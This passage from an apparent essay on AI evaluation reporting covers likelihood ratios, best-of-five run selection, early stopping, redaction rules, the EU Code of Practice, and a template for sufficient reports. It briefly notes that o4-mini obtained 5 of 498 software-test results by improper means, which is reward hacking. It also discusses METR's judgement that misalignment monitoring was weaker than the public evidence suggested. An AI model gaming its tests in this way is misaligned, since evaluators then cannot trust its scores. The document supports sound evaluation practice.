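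METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public version was not sufficient for judging the quality of the monitoring, because the withheld examples changed METR's view.

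Reviewers can tell the public whether this has happened without revealing what they saw. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. This amounts to a claim that, in the reviewers' judgement, the public version is sufficient for those conclusions, though the claim does not cover questions the reviewers didn't ask.

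The value of such a statement depends on the terms of the review. For Opus 5.5, METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks to study the model's effect on AI research. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Publishing these terms lets readers judge how much the evaluator could have found and how freely it could report.

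### The best of five runs

A redaction or a highlighted result raises a question that the data alone cannot answer: how did someone decide what to show? Let s(t | x) be the probability that the evaluators publish report t after seeing data x. The probability of the report at ability θ is then

Σ f(x; θ) s(t | x),

summed over all the data sets x that could occur. If the evaluators fixed the rule in advance and published it, a reader can calculate this sum. If they chose what to report after seeing the results and did not say how, the reader doesn't know s, and so has no likelihood ratio.

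Consider a test in which each run contains ten attempts. As before, a model below the threshold succeeds in 5% of attempts and a model above it in 20%. The developer makes five runs and publishes only the best. If F(m; p) is the probability of at most m successes in one run, the probability that the best of five runs has exactly m is

F(m; p)⁵ − F(m − 1; p)⁵.

The reader's conclusion depends heavily on whether the developer mentions the other four runs:

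| Best run | Likelihood ratio for "above" if it were the only run | Correct ratio for the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.013 |
| 2 of 10 | 4.0 | 0.44 |
| 3 of 10 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 4 of 10 | 91 | 67 |

A reader who assumes that "2 of 10" came from a single run will conclude that the evidence favors the higher ability by 4 to 1. If it was the best of five runs, the evidence is more than 2 to 1 against the higher ability, because a model above the threshold would usually score higher at least once in five runs.

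Disclosing the rule corrects the ratio, but it doesn't restore the evidence in the missing runs. If the best run had two successes and the others had none, the complete record is 2 of 50, which favours the lower ability by about 240 to 1. If all five runs had two successes, the record is 10 of 50, which favours the higher ability by about 1,100 to 1. The ratio of 0.44 is a weighted average over these two cases and all those in between.

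Evaluators have good reason to look at the best run, because an attacker can also try several times and keep the best result, but they can report the other four runs with it. Readers should not have to guess whether a reported result was typical, the best or the worst, because developers have an incentive to show the worst run when they want to reassure people and the best when they want to advertise a model's skill.

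Redactions can be selective in the same way. When a company decides case by case what to remove, a gap may be a sign of bad news. But if it always removes the same category of information, such as details of its security systems, readers can't infer from a gap whether the missing information was favourable. A published rule for redactions therefore helps readers for the same reason as a published rule for choosing runs.

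### When evaluators stop early

Stopping a test early does not change the likelihood ratio if the decision to stop depends only on the results so far and the evaluators publish all of them, as in the earlier case of stopping at the sixth success. Early stopping can still look as suspicious as hiding runs.

The error rates do change. Suppose evaluators want to show that a success rate is below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of making this claim when the rate is exactly 10%. In a test of fixed length, they could make the claim after no successes in 29 attempts, one or fewer in 46, or two or fewer in 61. Now suppose they check at each of these points and stop as soon as they can make the claim:

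| Point at which they stop | Chance of first making the claim there, if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|
| No successes in 29 attempts | 4.7% |
| One success in 46 attempts | 2.5% |
| Two successes in 61 attempts | 1.8% |
| Any of the three | 9.0% |

Each of the three tests alone would keep the error below 5%, but using them in turn nearly doubles it. If the evaluators kept adding checks of the same kind, they would be certain to make the false claim eventually. A reader who relies on the error rate therefore needs to know the plan as well as the two counts.

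Accidents can also end a test. The UK AI Security Institute ran its hardest simulated network attack with several OpenAI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. An older model used as a control failed every time.

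The fault had nothing to do with the model, so the right record for GPT-6 Astra is 11 of 11. This favours a success rate of 90% over one of 50% by about 640 to 1. A table showing "11 of 12" would count the interruption as a failure and cut the ratio to about 130 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 gives a ratio of about 1,160 to 1. Nearly all of the apparent gap between "12 of 12" and "11 of 12" would come from how one broken run was counted, so the report has to include the reason the run ended.

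### Existing rules and proposals

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires more than most reporting rules. Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models before release. The report must include the results and methods of the relevant evaluations, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The developer must also add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and provide a larger random sample if the office asks.

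Random selection is the valuable part of this rule, because it stops a developer from choosing flattering examples. But five transcripts can reliably reveal only common problems. A fault has to affect about 45% of transcripts before a sample of five has a 95% chance of including one. On the software test where o4-mini got 5 of its 498 results by improper means, five random transcripts would have had about a 5% chance of including any of them. The right to ask for more is therefore essential. The rule helps the AI Office but not the public, which may receive only a summary.

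*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose in public reports of chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can interpret the results. It covers how the test relates to a threat, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how people perform on it. It also includes the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. A report that followed the standard would fill several of the gaps in the first table above, but it would not always be sufficient, because a mean, an interval and a number of runs do not determine the score on each item.

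In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 2026), the US standards institute NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider pool that the questions represent. The two estimates can be the same, but the second is more uncertain because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. To separate these sources of variation, NIST uses regression models in which each question has its own difficulty. Fitting these models requires the results for each question.

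The strongest case for releasing results item by item is that developers cannot know in advance which summary a later reader will need, since thresholds, item weights and preferred statistical models all change. Readers with the item results can calculate the plain total, a total with newer weights, or the spread of success rates across tasks, and can check for strange patterns of answers, whereas a summary limits them to the calculations its author had in mind.

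Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for publishing the evidence behind judgements about the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and companies' claims about it are often too imprecise to verify. When outside investigators publish their evidence and not only a verdict, readers can judge how well they investigated, other scientists can disagree with them on the merits, and rival companies can copy what works.

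### Reasons to withhold evidence

Some test results are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to obtain ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. In the passage Turner reproduces, the company explains that even describing the findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. It published only the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at combining known biology into new threats.

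OpenAI's decision to withhold the ideas is easy to defend, but it could still have reported how many sessions there were and how many ideas each expert considered both new and workable. As the earlier example of the new ideas showed, such counts can separate strong evidence from weak. Developers can also replace the names of pathogens with code letters, so that the marks do not reveal which pathogens a model handles best.

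Leakage is a second worry, because a model trained on published test questions will do well on them without having the ability they measure. Anthropic trusts its RNA and viral shell tests partly because the sequences are unpublished. For the same reason, OpenAI built a test from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. These tests would lose their value if the companies published the questions. Publishing the marks is much less risky, because an entry such as "Item 17: pass, pass, fail" doesn't help a model that later sees it in training, as long as nobody can match the number to a question.

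Transcripts are harder to release safely, since they usually contain both the question and much of the answer. Later models can also learn from them what a test looks like. This is a reason to show transcripts to auditors under controlled conditions, or to publish only those from tests the developer has retired.

The work involved is a weaker objection to publishing marks than to publishing transcripts. A battery of 1,000 items with eight attempts per item produces 8,000 pass/fail marks, which fit into a kilobyte. Transcripts take more work to prepare because someone has to check them for hazards, private data and trade secrets. Cotra acknowledges that limited time and the need to protect intellectual property rule out perfect transparency. METR's own report on a security incident at OpenAI, for example, described its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code.

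### A template for a sufficient report

The template below combines these proposals with results from the earlier sections. Most of it would fit in a spreadsheet attached to a system card.

| What to report | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The mark for every attempt at every item, with its session, order, time and cost | An average hides one task that the model always solves, or a broken tool that spoiled a whole session |
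| Each item's subject, estimated difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor, with uncertainties | A plain total ranks weak evidence above strong, and nobody can reweight the items for a revised threshold |
| The fitted statistical model, the checks chosen in advance and their results | Readers trust a total that is sufficient only under a false assumption |
| Every run, including discarded ones, with the rules for selecting results and for stopping | Readers take the best of five runs for a typical one, or calculate the wrong error rate |
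| The log-likelihood across the whole range of ability, with the level that the developer equates with the threshold | A pass/fail band reverses the evidence, or readers with different priors cannot use it |
| Randomly sampled transcripts, or an auditor's report on them | Refusals, shortcuts and grading errors go unnoticed behind the marks |

The fifth entry is the least familiar, but it can be very short. For six successes in fifty independent attempts, a developer could print this, with the best-fitting rate of 12% set to zero:

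| Success rate | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, in nats | −6.01 | −1.89 | −0.11 | 0 | −1.13 | −4.57 |

To compare any two success rates, a reader subtracts one entry from the other. For 20% against 5%, the difference is 0.76 nats, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.1. A reader with a prior over the whole range can multiply that prior by these likelihoods and needs nothing else from the test. With an item response model, the top row would show abilities instead of success rates. If two statistical models are both plausible, the developer can print a row for each, on a common scale so that readers can also compare the models.

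The largest change from present practice would be to state the level of ability that corresponds to the threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI equates CB-2 or High with a particular level of performance. Any such figure would be a rough judgement, but the companies already make that judgement implicitly whenever they decide that results fall short. If they wrote it down as a range before the tests, readers could accept the data and still disagree with the judgement. The range would also answer Mowshowitz's question about which results would have led to a different verdict.

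The developer should first finalize the complete list of transcripts, then let someone else choose from it at random. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given fault that affects 5% of the transcripts. If passes are rare, a random sample of all attempts may contain none, so the auditor can sample passes and failures separately and report the rate for each. If the developer cannot release the transcripts, the auditor can publish how many it read, how many marks it would change and in which direction, and whether anything withheld would alter the conclusion.
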